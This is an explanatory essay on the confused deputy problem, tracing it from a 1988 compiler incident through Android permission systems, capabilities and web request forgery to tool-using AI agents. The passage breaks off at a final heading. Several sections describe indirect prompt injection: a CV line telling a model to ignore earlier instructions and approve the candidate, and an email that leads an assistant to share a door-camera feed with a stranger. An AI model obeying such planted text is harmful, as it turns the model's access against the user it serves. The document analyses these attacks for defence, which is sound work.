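# The confused deputy problem in AI agents and in connected physical devices

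## The original case and the basic concepts

The confused deputy problem is a security failure in computer systems. A confused deputy is a trusted component, usually a program, that another party leads into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. A component's authority is everything it can do, directly or through other components, such as overwriting a file or unlocking a door. An attacker can succeed without a stolen password if a request reaches a program that has more authority than the attacker and acts without regard to whose request it is.

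The first published case, from 1988, concerned a program on a shared commercial computer. The same pattern now occurs in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling on outside tools, and in cameras, locks and other physical devices that take commands over a network. A phone's operating system checks every request an app makes for the camera or microphone, so there is one known place where a request can be refused. Agents and networked devices can receive input and act through many routes, and it is hard to say how much of the phone's protection remains when no single checkpoint covers them all. The 1988 case gives part of the answer because it shows what a checkpoint can and cannot do even when every request passes through it.

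### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging information could give the compiler the name of a file to write it to.

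Hardy and his colleagues also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote them to a file named STAT, also in SYSX, and that name was built into the compiler. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a permission called the "home files" licence. The operating system let any program with this licence write files in the program's own directory.

SYSX also contained a file called BILL, which held the billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its licence. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them. The same thing would have happened whether or not the user meant any harm,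 which the story leaves open.

Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, because its job was to write to the file the user named. He does consider checks that one might add to it. The compiler could refuse file names that point outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse names that begin with SYSX, but nobody had invented that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to the SYSX directory might well want output there. Or it could refuse BILL in particular, but BILL was not the only sensitive file in the directory, and somebody would have to revise the compiler each time a new one arrived.

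All of these checks require the compiler to infer the user's permissions from a name, which doesn't contain that information.

The alternative is to change the operating system's rules about which programs may open which files, but this had proved difficult at Tymshare. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each clause that allowed a new kind of access created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. The compiler's code, for example, was correct when it was written but became wrong when the programmers added the licence, even though nobody had changed the line that did the damage. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file, and Hardy adds that even then the right change would not have been obvious.

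Moving BILL somewhere safer would not have been enough either. Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too, and the compiler cannot do its work without permission to write to STAT. A user who named STAT as the debugging file would have destroyed the statistics in the same way. Reducing a deputy's permissions limits what can go wrong, but the remaining permissions can still be misused.

Tymshare's actual repair was better than any of these. It added a system call, a request that programs can make of the operating system, which let the compiler "switch hats", or choose which of two authorities it was using. Under the user's hat, the request to open BILL fails, as it should. Under its own hat, the compiler can still write to STAT. This solves the problem with the billing file. Hardy's objections to it, unlike the earlier ones, are about how well the scheme generalized and how much of the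 system had to change. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and it was not clear how to extend the scheme to forms of authority other than access to files. The changes also spread through the system instead of staying in one place.

The hats work because they address what Hardy sees as the main problem, that the compiler "serves two masters". A user who runs the compiler lends it their authority, and the licence gives it further authority over SYSX. The compiler should have written debugging output under the user's authority and statistics under the licence's, but it could not tell the operating system which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy's preferred solution was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both name a resource and permit its use.

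### What the operating system checked

The compiler's power over SYSX is an example of *ambient authority*: authority that a program exercises merely by naming a resource, without saying which of its permissions it is using. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) connect this to the separation between a resource's name and the permission to use it in systems that attach to each resource a list of who may use it. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name and the compiler supplied the permission, and the operating system combined them without recording that they came from different sources.

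A stricter guard would not necessarily have prevented the loss. The classic statement of strictness is the principle of *complete mediation*, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), thirteen years before the story was published. Under this principle, a system checks every access to every object. They picture a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard at the door. A *gateway* is a component that plays the guard's part. All requests for a resource must pass through it, and it can refuse them.

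The operating system at Tymshare was such a gateway for files, and it did check the request to open BILL. It allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. Saltzer and Schroeder had written that complete mediation also requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. They use the term *principal* for the entity to which a system grants permissions and which is therefore accountable for their use. In ordinary terms, it is the person, program or organisation for whom an action takes place. The user was the principal behind the request to open BILL, but the operating system attributed the request to the compiler.

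So a gateway that sees every request can still let a confused deputy's request through. Devices and agents that lack a single gateway do lose a place where requests could be refused. But restoring one would not by itself fully protect them against this failure if it cannot tell on whose behalf a request is made.

### A formal definition, and where it needs mending

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the pattern an exact form. Call a pair (*o*, *r*) of an operation and a resource a privilege, and let Priv(*p*) be the set of privileges that a principal *p* has. There is a confused deputy when, for some user *U*, some deputy *D* and some privilege (*o*, *r*):

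1. (*o*, *r*) is not in Priv(*U*), so the user lacks the privilege;
2. (*o*, *r*) is in Priv(*D*), so the deputy has it;
3. *U* sends a request to *D*;
4. as a consequence of that request, *D* carries out *o* on *r*.

The compiler fits this definition, with *o* as writing and *r* as BILL. The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, through its licence. The user ran the compiler and named BILL as the output file, so the compiler overwrote it.

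Unfortunately, the statistics file also meets all four conditions. The user isn't allowed to write to STAT, the compiler is, the user asks the compiler to run, and the compiler writes to STAT as a result. Yet nothing has gone wrong, because the compiler is just keeping its records. Much ordinary delegation also meets the conditions. A customer who pays through an online payment service has no power to move money inside the banking system, but the service does, and it uses that power because the customer asked.

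Gallo sees the difficulty and also asks whether the request picked out the target, and whether the requester was entitled to bring the action about, regardless of whether the requester could perform it directly. The compiler chose STAT by itself, so writing the statistics counts as the compiler's own action. The paying customer picked out the payment but was entitled to cause it. Only the BILL case is a confused deputy under the refined definition, because the user picked out the target and caused something the user had no right to cause.

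The refinement also covers the case where the user names STAT as the debugging file. The program, the file and the operation are then the same as in the harmless case, and only the origin of the target differs. A check of only the program, file and operation therefore cannot distinguish misuse from housekeeping. It also needs information about what led to the request. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) describes the general problem as a separation of authority from causality, which occurs when a request starts with a certain set of privileges and a later component uses a privilege outside that set because it holds that privilege independently.

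This clearly improves on the four conditions, but it requires a written record of what the requester was entitled to cause. Such a record existed for the files of a 1970s computer. It is much less clear that one exists for a request in plain English, where the software fills in whatever the request leaves out. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal but does not specify which operations, objects or recipients it covers.

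### Agents, tool calls and planted instructions

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly. A *tool call* is a request from the model, with concrete values, that software outside the model carries out. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a simple version in which a developer tells the model to write a line in a fixed format whenever it needs to search the user's mail. Ordinary code watches the model's output for that format, extracts the search terms, runs the search, and adds the results to the model's next input. The model only produces text, and the code around it holds the passwords and access rights.

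An agent usually needs more than one call to complete a task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant whose user wants a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. The assistant searches a recipe database, asks the user to choose, fetches the list of ingredients, checks the pantry and places an order. At each step, the model picks its next action based on the user's original request, everything that has happened so far, and whatever it has stored from earlier sessions. Text from the recipe database therefore helps determine what the assistant orders.

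This makes *indirect prompt injection* possible, in which somebody plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows that line, the candidate has in effect given it an order despite having no access to the recruiter's system.

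Some instructions from outside sources are legitimate. A cooking assistant, for example, should follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though a stranger wrote it. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an indirect prompt injection only if it comes from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition requires judgement and is harder to check by machine than the first.

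### Two meanings of the term

Writers on AI agents now use "confused deputy" in two senses, and the difference affects which remedies make sense.

In the narrow sense, a known user gets something that only the agent may access. Siu and colleagues imagine an employee who asks a company's agent for a list of everyone's salaries. The employee has properly logged in but has no right to see the personnel database. The agent has access for administrative work and answers with its own permissions when it should have used the employee's. Siu and colleagues treat this and indirect prompt injection as separate kinds of attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the narrow sense to requests between agents. An agent without permission for some action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. The report adds that language models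 are especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.

In the wide sense of the term, an agent is a confused deputy when text planted by a stranger steers it. Willison was already using the term this way in April 2023, for an assistant that obeys an email telling it to delete all of its owner's mail. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls it the "classic" pattern when attacker-controlled input leads a privileged component to misuse its authority. The attacker in that paper controls content but not the code, the tools or the policy. The definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) is worded even more broadly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

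The wide sense keeps the core of the 1988 definition, since a party without authority still gets an effect through a component that has it, but there are reasons for caution about calling it a fair extension. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that the traditional doubt was about which principal a deputy serves, whereas with planted text the doubt is about what the principal intended. Surapani and colleagues, who favour the wide sense, list other differences. An agent chooses its actions probabilistically, and the choice depends on the wording it receives. It uses authority from several parties at once, including the user, the company that runs the agent, and the services it calls. The hostile request arrives buried in a document or an email, whereas Tymshare's user typed a file name into a command.

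### A household assistant

An invented household makes the two senses easier to compare. Its owner uses an AI agent as an assistant. The assistant reads her mail and can share the live feed from her front-door camera, because she sometimes wants her sister to see who is there. The camera is an *IoT device*, a physical object that senses or acts and connects to a network. The assistant sends its commands to the camera through a *hub*, a device or cloud service that relays commands and readings among IoT devices.

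One morning the owner asks for a summary of the night's mail. In one of the messages, a stranger asks the assistant to share the door camera's live feed with an outside address. Suppose the assistant complies. It makes a tool call with two values, the camera and the address. The hub confirms that the assistant has permission to share the feed and opens the stream, and the owner receives a good summary of her mail.

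The stranger is *U* in the formal definition. The stranger is not allowed to share the feed, but the assistant is. If planted text counts as a request, then the email is one, and the sharing results from it, so all four conditions hold. The case also meets the refined definition, because the stranger specified both the camera and the address and had no right to cause the sharing.

But suppose the hub, or whatever else checks permissions, treats the owner as the user because she set the assistant to work. Then the first condition fails, because she is entitled to share her own camera's feed with anyone. An assistant that limits itself to her permissions will still send the feed to the stranger. The same precaution does work against a confused deputy in the narrow sense. For example, a lodger in the same house might ask the assistant for the feed, though his account lets him ask about the heating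 but not view the camera. If the assistant uses his permissions instead of its own, he doesn't get the feed. For the stranger's email, the assistant's action has to be compared with what the owner asked for that morning, which was a summary.

Several of the repairs that failed at Tymshare fail here too, for much the same reasons. A rule against outside addresses would also block the sister's address. A list of forbidden addresses would need a new entry for every new stranger. In the compiler, separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could assign each piece a hat. The assistant has no such separate pieces, because a single model takes in the owner's request and the stranger's message together and produces the tool call from the whole.

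David C regards this as a difference in kind. He argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because it draws no inherent distinction between data and instructions. In his view, designers can cure the classical problem, but with language models they can only reduce the likelihood and the damage. Gallo claims to make the confused deputy impossible, even for an agent that reads a poisoned document. The two positions are closer than they sound, because David C describes what a model may be led to attempt, while Gallo's guarantee concerns which actions the surrounding system accepts as valid. The guarantee allows that a misled agent may attempt anything. In the household, it protects the feed only if the component that receives the request to share it can trace that request back to the original request for a summary, and the assistant has no other way to send the pictures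 out.

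## How phones guard cameras and sensors with one gateway

The best argument for a single gateway is that a phone's designers can assume very little about the software it will run. Developers can write Android apps in any programming language, and users can install them from unvetted sources. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) concludes that protection cannot depend on how a developer built an app. It has to work while the app runs, at the boundary around it. A check at that boundary covers both careless and hostile apps, including future ones, and gives the user one place to refuse or withdraw access.

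The alternative is to trust each app to guard itself, but there is little evidence that apps do this well. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen Android apps that offered functions to other apps. Only one checked its callers' permissions at run time to protect a background function. Developers have little reason to add such checks, since misuse harms the phone's owner and not the app.

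### Why an app cannot go around the gateway

Android runs each app in its own isolated process. Rules that take effect when the phone starts, and that apps cannot change, allow only the operating system's own services to communicate with the sensor hardware. An app that needs a photo, a sound recording or a location must ask one of these services, which refuses if the app lacks the relevant permission. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe the general principle as consent by several parties, in which an action goes ahead only if the user, the platform and the app's developer all agree.

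This arrangement resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's wall with one guarded door, but it has the same weakness as the file checks at Tymshare, because apps can use each other's functions. Android supports this deliberately, so that developers can offer functions to other apps without waiting for Google to build them into the system. Mayrhofer and colleagues list the abuse of such functions among the threats to Android.

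### When an app without permission asks one that has it

Felt and colleagues call the resulting failure *permission re-delegation* and present it as a special case of the confused deputy. It happens when an app with a user-granted permission performs a protected operation for an app that lacks that permission, without the user's involvement.

To see how common the danger was, the researchers surveyed 872 Android apps, 16 that came with the system and 856 of the most popular free and paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had permissions and exposed an unprotected background function to other apps. 320 apps, or 37%, met this test, including 11 of the 16 system apps. The researchers then searched the system apps' code for routes from a public function to a protected operation, and built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five of those apps. Their search tool could not follow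 every kind of route, so there may well have been more.

One of the five was Settings, the phone's main control panel. When the user pressed certain buttons, the Settings screen sent a message to another part of the same app, which then switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off. That part accepted the same message from any app, so even an app with no permissions could make these changes. As with the compiler, the operating system checked the permissions of the program making the change, in this case Settings, instead of those of whoever requested it. Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

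Felt and colleagues proposed a repair, IPC Inspection, named after inter-process communication, the messages that programs send one another. When a requester *R* sends a message to a deputy *D*, the operating system reduces the deputy's permissions to those that both have:

Priv′(*D*) = Priv(*D*) ∩ Priv(*R*)

The reductions accumulate along a chain, so a hostile app gains nothing by going through an intermediary. The system normally starts a separate copy of the deputy to handle the request, so that the user's own session doesn't lose permissions halfway through. The prototype stopped all the attacks from the survey.

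The rule also blocks harmless requests. An app called Beer Cloud found bars that served a particular beer, and used a separate barcode scanner app to read the label. Beer Cloud had no camera permission and didn't need one, because the scanner prompted the user before doing anything. Under IPC Inspection, which was meant to limit apps' authority, Beer Cloud would have to obtain the camera permission itself and could then use the camera for other purposes. Of 20 randomly chosen apps, 11 deliberately offered functions to other apps or used functions that other apps offered, so their developers might have had to make changes.

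To keep apps working, Felt and colleagues made an exception for replies, which don't reduce the permissions of the app that receives them. Otherwise Beer Cloud would lose its location permission as soon as it received the barcode from the scanner, which had no such permission, and could no longer look for nearby bars. The researchers acknowledge that a malicious reply could steer a privileged app into a harmful action, but they don't defend against that attack.

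### Tying access to the user's own tap

Even without the side effects, comparing permissions would not show whether the user wanted a photo at that moment. The user shows this by pressing a camera button. In their 2012 paper *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed that the operating system treat the press as permission.

In this design, an app's camera button is an *access control gadget*, a button that belongs to a trusted program called a resource monitor. The app only reserves space for it on the screen. Each type of resource has its own monitor, and only that monitor can reach the device. When the user taps the button for a single photo, the monitor takes the picture and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot reuse the permission later, when the camera may be pointing at something else.

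Security then depends on whether the tap is genuine. The operating system stops apps from drawing over a working gadget or generating taps on it. It also activates a gadget only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app cannot move or reveal one just as the user taps. Tapping a fake gadget grants no access, so a fake is useless to an attacker.

The design suits most apps. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed sensitive resources only in direct response to a user's action. After they allowed for scheduled access and similar arrangements, only five needed permanent access. The design also matches what people already believe. In one of their surveys, most of the 186 respondents thought an app could not use the camera until they pressed the button, although Android at the time gave apps permanent access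 at installation. A determined attacker could still trick people into real taps, for example by using location gadgets as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe.

The more serious gap is that a gadget deals only with the app that the user touched. *AWare* (Petracca, Reineh and colleagues, 2017) has the same limit. It ties each sensor request to a particular user input, which adds 2.28 decisions per app on average. Neither design follows a request that one app passes to another, and voice assistants do much of their work through such requests.

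### EnTrust and the path behind a request

*Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs* (Petracca, Grossklags and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to fill this gap with EnTrust, a modified version of Android 7.1. EnTrust was meant to ensure that every use of a sensor traced back to a user's input and that the user had approved the whole sequence of programs in between.

The system records three kinds of event:

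- An input event (*w*, *p*₁, *t*₁) means that the user pressed the button or gave the voice command *w*, and program *p*₁ received it at time *t*₁.
- A handoff (*p*₁, *p*₂, *t*₂) means that *p*₁ passed the task to *p*₂.
- A sensor request (*p*₂, *o*, *s*, *t*₃) means that *p*₂ asked to perform operation *o* on sensor *s*.

Together these form a *delegation graph*, whose arrows run from inputs through programs to sensors. When a sensor request arrives, EnTrust follows the arrows backwards to the input that started it. The result is a delegation path:

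(*w*, *p*₁, *t*₁) → (*p*₁, *p*₂, *t*₂) → (*p*₂, *o*, *s*, *t*₃)

Suppose a user tells a malicious voice assistant to create a note. The assistant creates it, but also requests a screenshot from the phone's screen capture service while a credit card number is visible. The capture service is allowed to record the screen, but the path of requests shows that it is doing so for the assistant, after the user asked only for a note.

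This works only if each request can be traced back along a single path. If a program receives two inputs before it hands anything off, or two handoffs before it uses a sensor, EnTrust cannot determine which one led to the request. A hostile app could exploit this by sending its own request to a camera app just as that app is handling the user's, making the two indistinguishable. Tracking data inside every program might resolve the ambiguity, but it can be slow or imprecise.

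EnTrust controls the timing instead. It gives a program one distinct input at a time and accepts a resulting sensor request only within a fixed period. While a program is working on a user-initiated handoff, EnTrust holds back other handoffs to that program. It also delivers user-initiated handoffs first so that they finish quickly. Users act slowly enough not to notice the delays. In Petracca and colleagues' measurements, the shortest gap between two different inputs to the same program was 211 milliseconds, while programs took at most 22 milliseconds to respond. For handoffs, the shortest gap was 171 milliseconds and the longest response was 15. A limit of 150 milliseconds therefore left enough time to identify a path before the next event arrived.

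EnTrust then prompts the user to approve the whole path. In the example, the user decides whether the assistant may activate the screen capture service to record the screen in response to the command "create a note". EnTrust stores an approval and reuses it when the same input leads to exactly the same path. If the input later leads to a different path, EnTrust discards the approval and prompts the user again.

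### What happened when people used it

The laboratory study had 44 participants in four groups of 11. Two groups used ordinary Android with *first-use approval*, in which the phone prompts the user the first time an app requests a sensor and then saves the answer. The other two used EnTrust. The researchers warned one group on each system that attacks were possible.

After some practice with the phone, everyone did three tasks. In one, they dictated a note to an assistant that secretly captured the screen. In another, they asked Google Assistant for a selfie, and it opened a camera app that also recorded sound and location. In the third, they asked to deposit a cheque, and the same camera app photographed the cheque before it opened the real banking app. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

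| Task | First-use, no warning | EnTrust, no warning | First-use, warned | EnTrust, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 81% | 27% | 55% | 0% |
| Selfie | 81% | 18% | 55% | 0% |
| Cheque | 73% | 9% | 55% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure, a 54 to 64% improvement, is the difference in percentage points between the two groups that had no warning.

Much of EnTrust's advantage came from asking again when an app used an old permission for a new purpose. With ordinary Android's first-use approval and no warning, 26 of 33 attacks succeeded, and in 18 of those the participant saw no question because they had approved the app earlier. Participants with a warning refused every malicious request they saw, but more than half of the attacks on them still succeeded because of earlier approvals. EnTrust's wording probably helped too. When a question appeared, participants without a warning allowed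 the attack in 8 of 15 cases on ordinary Android and 6 of 33 with EnTrust, though these numbers are small.

*EnTrust* (Petracca, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the work, reports a reduction of 47 to 67 percentage points across the groups with and without a warning, in a study of 60 participants. Nobody refused a legitimate request during the practice tasks. But the hostile apps were all unfamiliar to the participants, and the researchers accept that people might refuse things they want in less obvious cases.

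Extra questions can annoy users, so nine other people used an EnTrust phone for a week to test how often it asked for approval. Ten popular apps needed no more approvals than under the first-use system. Five voice assistants needed three or four approvals each instead of one. All the approvals came in the first 72 hours, after which EnTrust reused the stored answers.

The first of these participants exposed a problem with EnTrust, which treated "take a selfie" and "take a picture of me" as different commands and requested approval for each. The researchers fixed this with Google's Dialogflow, software that groups phrases by meaning. The fix is sensible, but it makes the gateway partly dependent on how well the software interprets language. If the software wrongly grouped two commands, an approval for one would also cover the other.

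EnTrust slowed the phone by less than 1% and used about 5.5 kilobytes of memory per program. In a stress test, it delayed 1.15% of events, none by more than 9 milliseconds. It ran with 1,000 popular apps without blocking a legitimate operation.

### The conditions that make it work

These results depend on several conditions, most of which Petracca and colleagues state as assumptions:

1. The operating system, including its services and device drivers, is free of malicious code.
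2. Apps run in isolation and cannot interfere with each other's memory or processes.
3. Apps have no direct access to the sensors.
4. Every message by which one app can pass a task to another goes through the operating system.
5. Apps cannot fake the user's input or alter the questions that the user sees.
6. Different user inputs arrive slowly enough, and programs respond quickly enough, for the system to match each request to one input.

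"One gateway" is therefore a slight simplification. EnTrust needed checks on user input, on messages between apps and on the sensors themselves, because a check at the sensor alone would identify only the last program in the chain. A single operating system controls all three, so they function as one gateway.

Phones don't fully meet all of these conditions. *ARMOUR US* (Long, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies Android sensors that apps can read without any permission and that could leak private information. Requests for those sensors may pass through the operating system, but no permission check stops them. EnTrust also does not address what an app does with a picture or recording after the user has allowed it.

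### What phones do now

Commercial phones have adopted parts of this approach. Android 17, which Google released in 2026, has a location button that apps can place on their own screens. It gives an app the user's precise location temporarily, while the app is in use. Developers can change the button's colours, size and outline but not its central icon, CyberInsider reports. The button closely resembles an access control gadget. According to the Android Developers Blog (2026), a persistent indicator also appears when an app uses the location, as one already did for the camera and microphone, and tapping it shows which apps recently had access.

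Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17* quotes a Google executive who describes a wider move from permanent permissions to temporary ones. If that continues, it should weaken the most successful kind of attack in the EnTrust study, in which an app misused an approval from an earlier task. But temporary access alone does not reveal who prompted an app to use a sensor. In 2019, Petracca and colleagues described Apple's iOS as using first-use approval, like Android at the time.

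### The household assistant behind such a gateway

Suppose the household's door camera were one of the phone's own sensors and the assistant were an ordinary app. If the lodger's heating app asked the assistant for the video feed, IPC Inspection would stop it, because the heating app has no camera permission. IPC Inspection wouldn't stop the stranger's email, because the email reaches the assistant as the mail program's reply to the assistant's own request, and replies don't reduce permissions.

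EnTrust would handle this request better. It would trace the request back to the owner's command to summarise her mail, find no approval for that path, and prompt her to allow or deny the assistant's use of the door camera in response to that command. She would have good reason to deny it, since summarising mail doesn't require a camera.

But the protection depends on how she phrases her requests. Suppose she usually says "deal with my mail", and once approved camera access under that command because her sister had written to ask who was at the door. A path includes the programs, the operation and the sensor, but not the person who receives the pictures. The stranger's email would therefore produce the same path, and EnTrust would allow the request without prompting her.

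A language model may also need many seconds to read a night's mail, so its camera request would arrive long after EnTrust's 150-millisecond limit. If the limit were longer, the owner might give several commands before the first had finished, and EnTrust could no longer tell which one led to the request.

The door camera is separate from the phone's own sensors and takes its commands from the hub. Android 17 requires an app on the phone to get permission before it connects to devices on the local network, but a command that reaches the hub from a cloud service never passes through the phone.

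## Making permission travel with the request

A command that reaches the hub through the cloud bypasses the phone's checks, but it could carry its own permission. The hub would then check that permission, and the command's route would matter much less. Researchers who work on capabilities, among them Norm Hardy, Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee, Jonathan Shapiro, Tyler Close and Alan Karp, have long favoured this approach. They trace the confused deputy problem to the fact that, in most systems, a program names a resource in one step and gets permission to use it in another. Habitat Chronicles (2017) credits Hardy with the short version, "don't separate designation from authority", where designation means naming the resource.

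### The compiler with capabilities

With capabilities in place of file names, as Hardy proposed, the compiler would work like this:

1. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability to write to STAT. It gets no licence for the rest of SYSX and no capability to BILL.
2. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The user must already hold that capability.
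3. The compiler writes statistics through the first capability and debugging output through the second.

A user can no longer have BILL overwritten by typing its name, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. The user would have to give the compiler a capability to write to BILL, and doesn't have one. STAT is safe for the same reason. A colleague who is allowed to write to some file in SYSX can still give the compiler a capability for that file. The checks on file names could not safely allow such a write.

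The compiler never has to work out who the user is or what the user may do. When it chooses a file, it also chooses the authority, so it doesn't have to declare one separately for each request as it did with the two hats.

Hardy says that he and his colleagues had expected capabilities to fill most of the computer's storage, but that their capability systems turned out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. His company, Key Logic, had built one of these systems, so the comparison is not neutral.

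### Two properties that protect a deputy

Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties of this design. *No ambient authority* means that a program must select the authority it uses for each access. *No designation without authority* means that naming a resource always conveys the authority to use it.

They explain the difference with doors and keys. Ambient authority is like a door that opens automatically for anyone it recognises. If the doors need keys instead, people must choose which key to use, so the first property holds. But a person can still point to a door without having its key, so the second property doesn't hold.

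Keys alone would let the compiler avoid the accident. It could use its own key to write its records and a key supplied by the user to write the debugging output. This is safe as long as the compiler uses each key only for its intended purpose. If it tries every key it holds until one works, the user can again direct the debugging output to BILL.

The second property removes that risk and also implies the first. Every request has to identify a resource, so if identifying a resource always includes the authority to use it, every request also selects an authority. Miller and colleagues consider the confused deputy problem hopeless without the first property and best handled with the second. They argue that an access list cannot provide the second because the list is kept with the resource, and programs need a separate name to refer to that resource.

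Access granted through a capability can be revoked by using a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on. Miller and colleagues describe this in answer to critics who objected that nobody can take a capability back. In the household, the owner could give her sister a capability to a forwarder instead of to the camera. The owner could later end the access by disabling the forwarder. Her sister would still have the capability, but neither it nor any copy she gave away would reach the camera.

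### When a website borrows a visitor's login

The web has its own version of the compiler's accident, *cross-site request forgery*, in which one website causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. *Mashing with permission* (2008) gives an example with web mail:

1. A user logs in to her mail service. Her browser stores a cookie, a piece of data that identifies her, and attaches it to later requests to that service.
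2. She then visits an attacker's page. It contains a copy of the mail service's form for forwarding mail, with the attacker's address filled in, and a script that submits the form.
3. The browser sends the request to the mail service and attaches her cookie.
4. The service receives the same kind of request that its own form would produce, and starts to forward her mail to the attacker.

Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser acts both for the user, whose login it holds, and for the websites whose pages it displays, but it cannot indicate to the mail service which of them initiated a request. The service checks the request, but the cookie establishes only whose browser sent it, not whether the user meant to use her permission to forward mail.

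A common fix is for the mail service to put a long random secret in its own form and refuse any request without it. Browsers stop the attacker's page from reading the mail service's pages, so the attacker cannot copy the secret. The request then carries its own permission, much like a capability.

*Mashing with permission* extends this to whole web addresses. A *web-key* is a link that contains such a secret, so the link both names a resource and permits its use. If the secrets are 64 bits long and a million links are valid, an attacker making a thousand guesses a second would need 292 years for an even chance of finding a valid link. But anyone who obtains a link also obtains its permission. Browsers often send a site the address of the page a visitor came from, so the design puts the secret after the "#", in a part of the address that browsers leave out.

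In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Close argues that access lists cannot decide correctly when more than two principals interact, because the necessary information is lost between messages. The mail example involves three principals: the user, the attacker and the mail service.

### Where capabilities fall short

In 2009, Miller knew of no paper that responded to the capability researchers' analysis of the confused deputy. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) raised a formal objection. It defines what it means for a program to be free from confused deputy attacks and proves that capabilities do not always prevent them.

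They use a miniature programming language in which every memory cell has an owner. Code that runs for a principal may write only to cells whose owners rank no higher than that principal. The attacker can insert any code at one point in the program, but that code runs with the attacker's low rank. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever the attacker's code does, at least one of these conditions holds for every cell the attacker wants to change:

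1. **No control:** the cell would end with the same value whatever code the attacker inserted.
2. **Direct write:** the attacker could have written that final value to the cell without the deputy.

If the first condition holds, the attacker has no influence. If the second holds, the attacker doesn't need the deputy.

In Rajani and colleagues' strict model of capabilities, code cannot even obtain a write capability that the policy forbids it to use. This is enough for the compiler, because a user can pass it only a capability that the user could exercise directly. The second condition therefore holds for the debugging file.

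Now take two cells, *a* and *b*. The attacker can write to *a* but not to *b*, and the deputy can write to both. The deputy's whole program is a single instruction to copy *a* into *b*:

*b* := *a*

The attacker writes 42 into *a*, and the deputy copies it into *b*. The first condition fails because *b* would have held 41 if the attacker had written 41. The second fails because the attacker cannot write to *b*. The deputy had a capability to *b* from the start, so the attacker never handled one. Rajani and colleagues call this *implicit designation*, as opposed to the explicit designation in the compiler case, where the user names the file to overwrite. They suggest the example could represent an attack on a database through a web server that passes on whatever text it receives.

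An attacker can influence what the deputy writes without the deputy copying the attacker's value. In another of their examples, the deputy reads a true-or-false flag that the attacker controls, and writes 41 to a protected cell if the flag is true and 42 if it is false.

Capabilities do suffice if neither the deputy's code nor the computer's initial memory contains a capability to a cell that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that this condition excludes almost every useful program. They make an exception for code that the programmer has marked as *endorsed*, meaning that it deliberately lets outsiders influence a protected cell. A compiler's billing code needs this exception because a user's program legitimately affects the bill.

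Their alternative tracks provenance by labelling each value with the least trusted principal that influenced it. The system stops values with low labels from entering highly ranked cells. If the system tracks only copied values, their proof still needs the restriction on the deputy's code, but it needs the restriction on memory only for cells that the attacker cannot write to. If the system also tracks the effect of branches, such as the one on the flag, the proof needs neither restriction.

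| Attack | Ordinary permission check | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking branches too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User designates the billing file | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Deputy copies the attacker's value | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| Attacker's flag selects the value | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |

Tracking outside influence through a program's branches adds work while the program runs and stops some harmless programs, including one with no attacker in it. A programmer still has to endorse each legitimate outside influence.

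### How capability researchers respond

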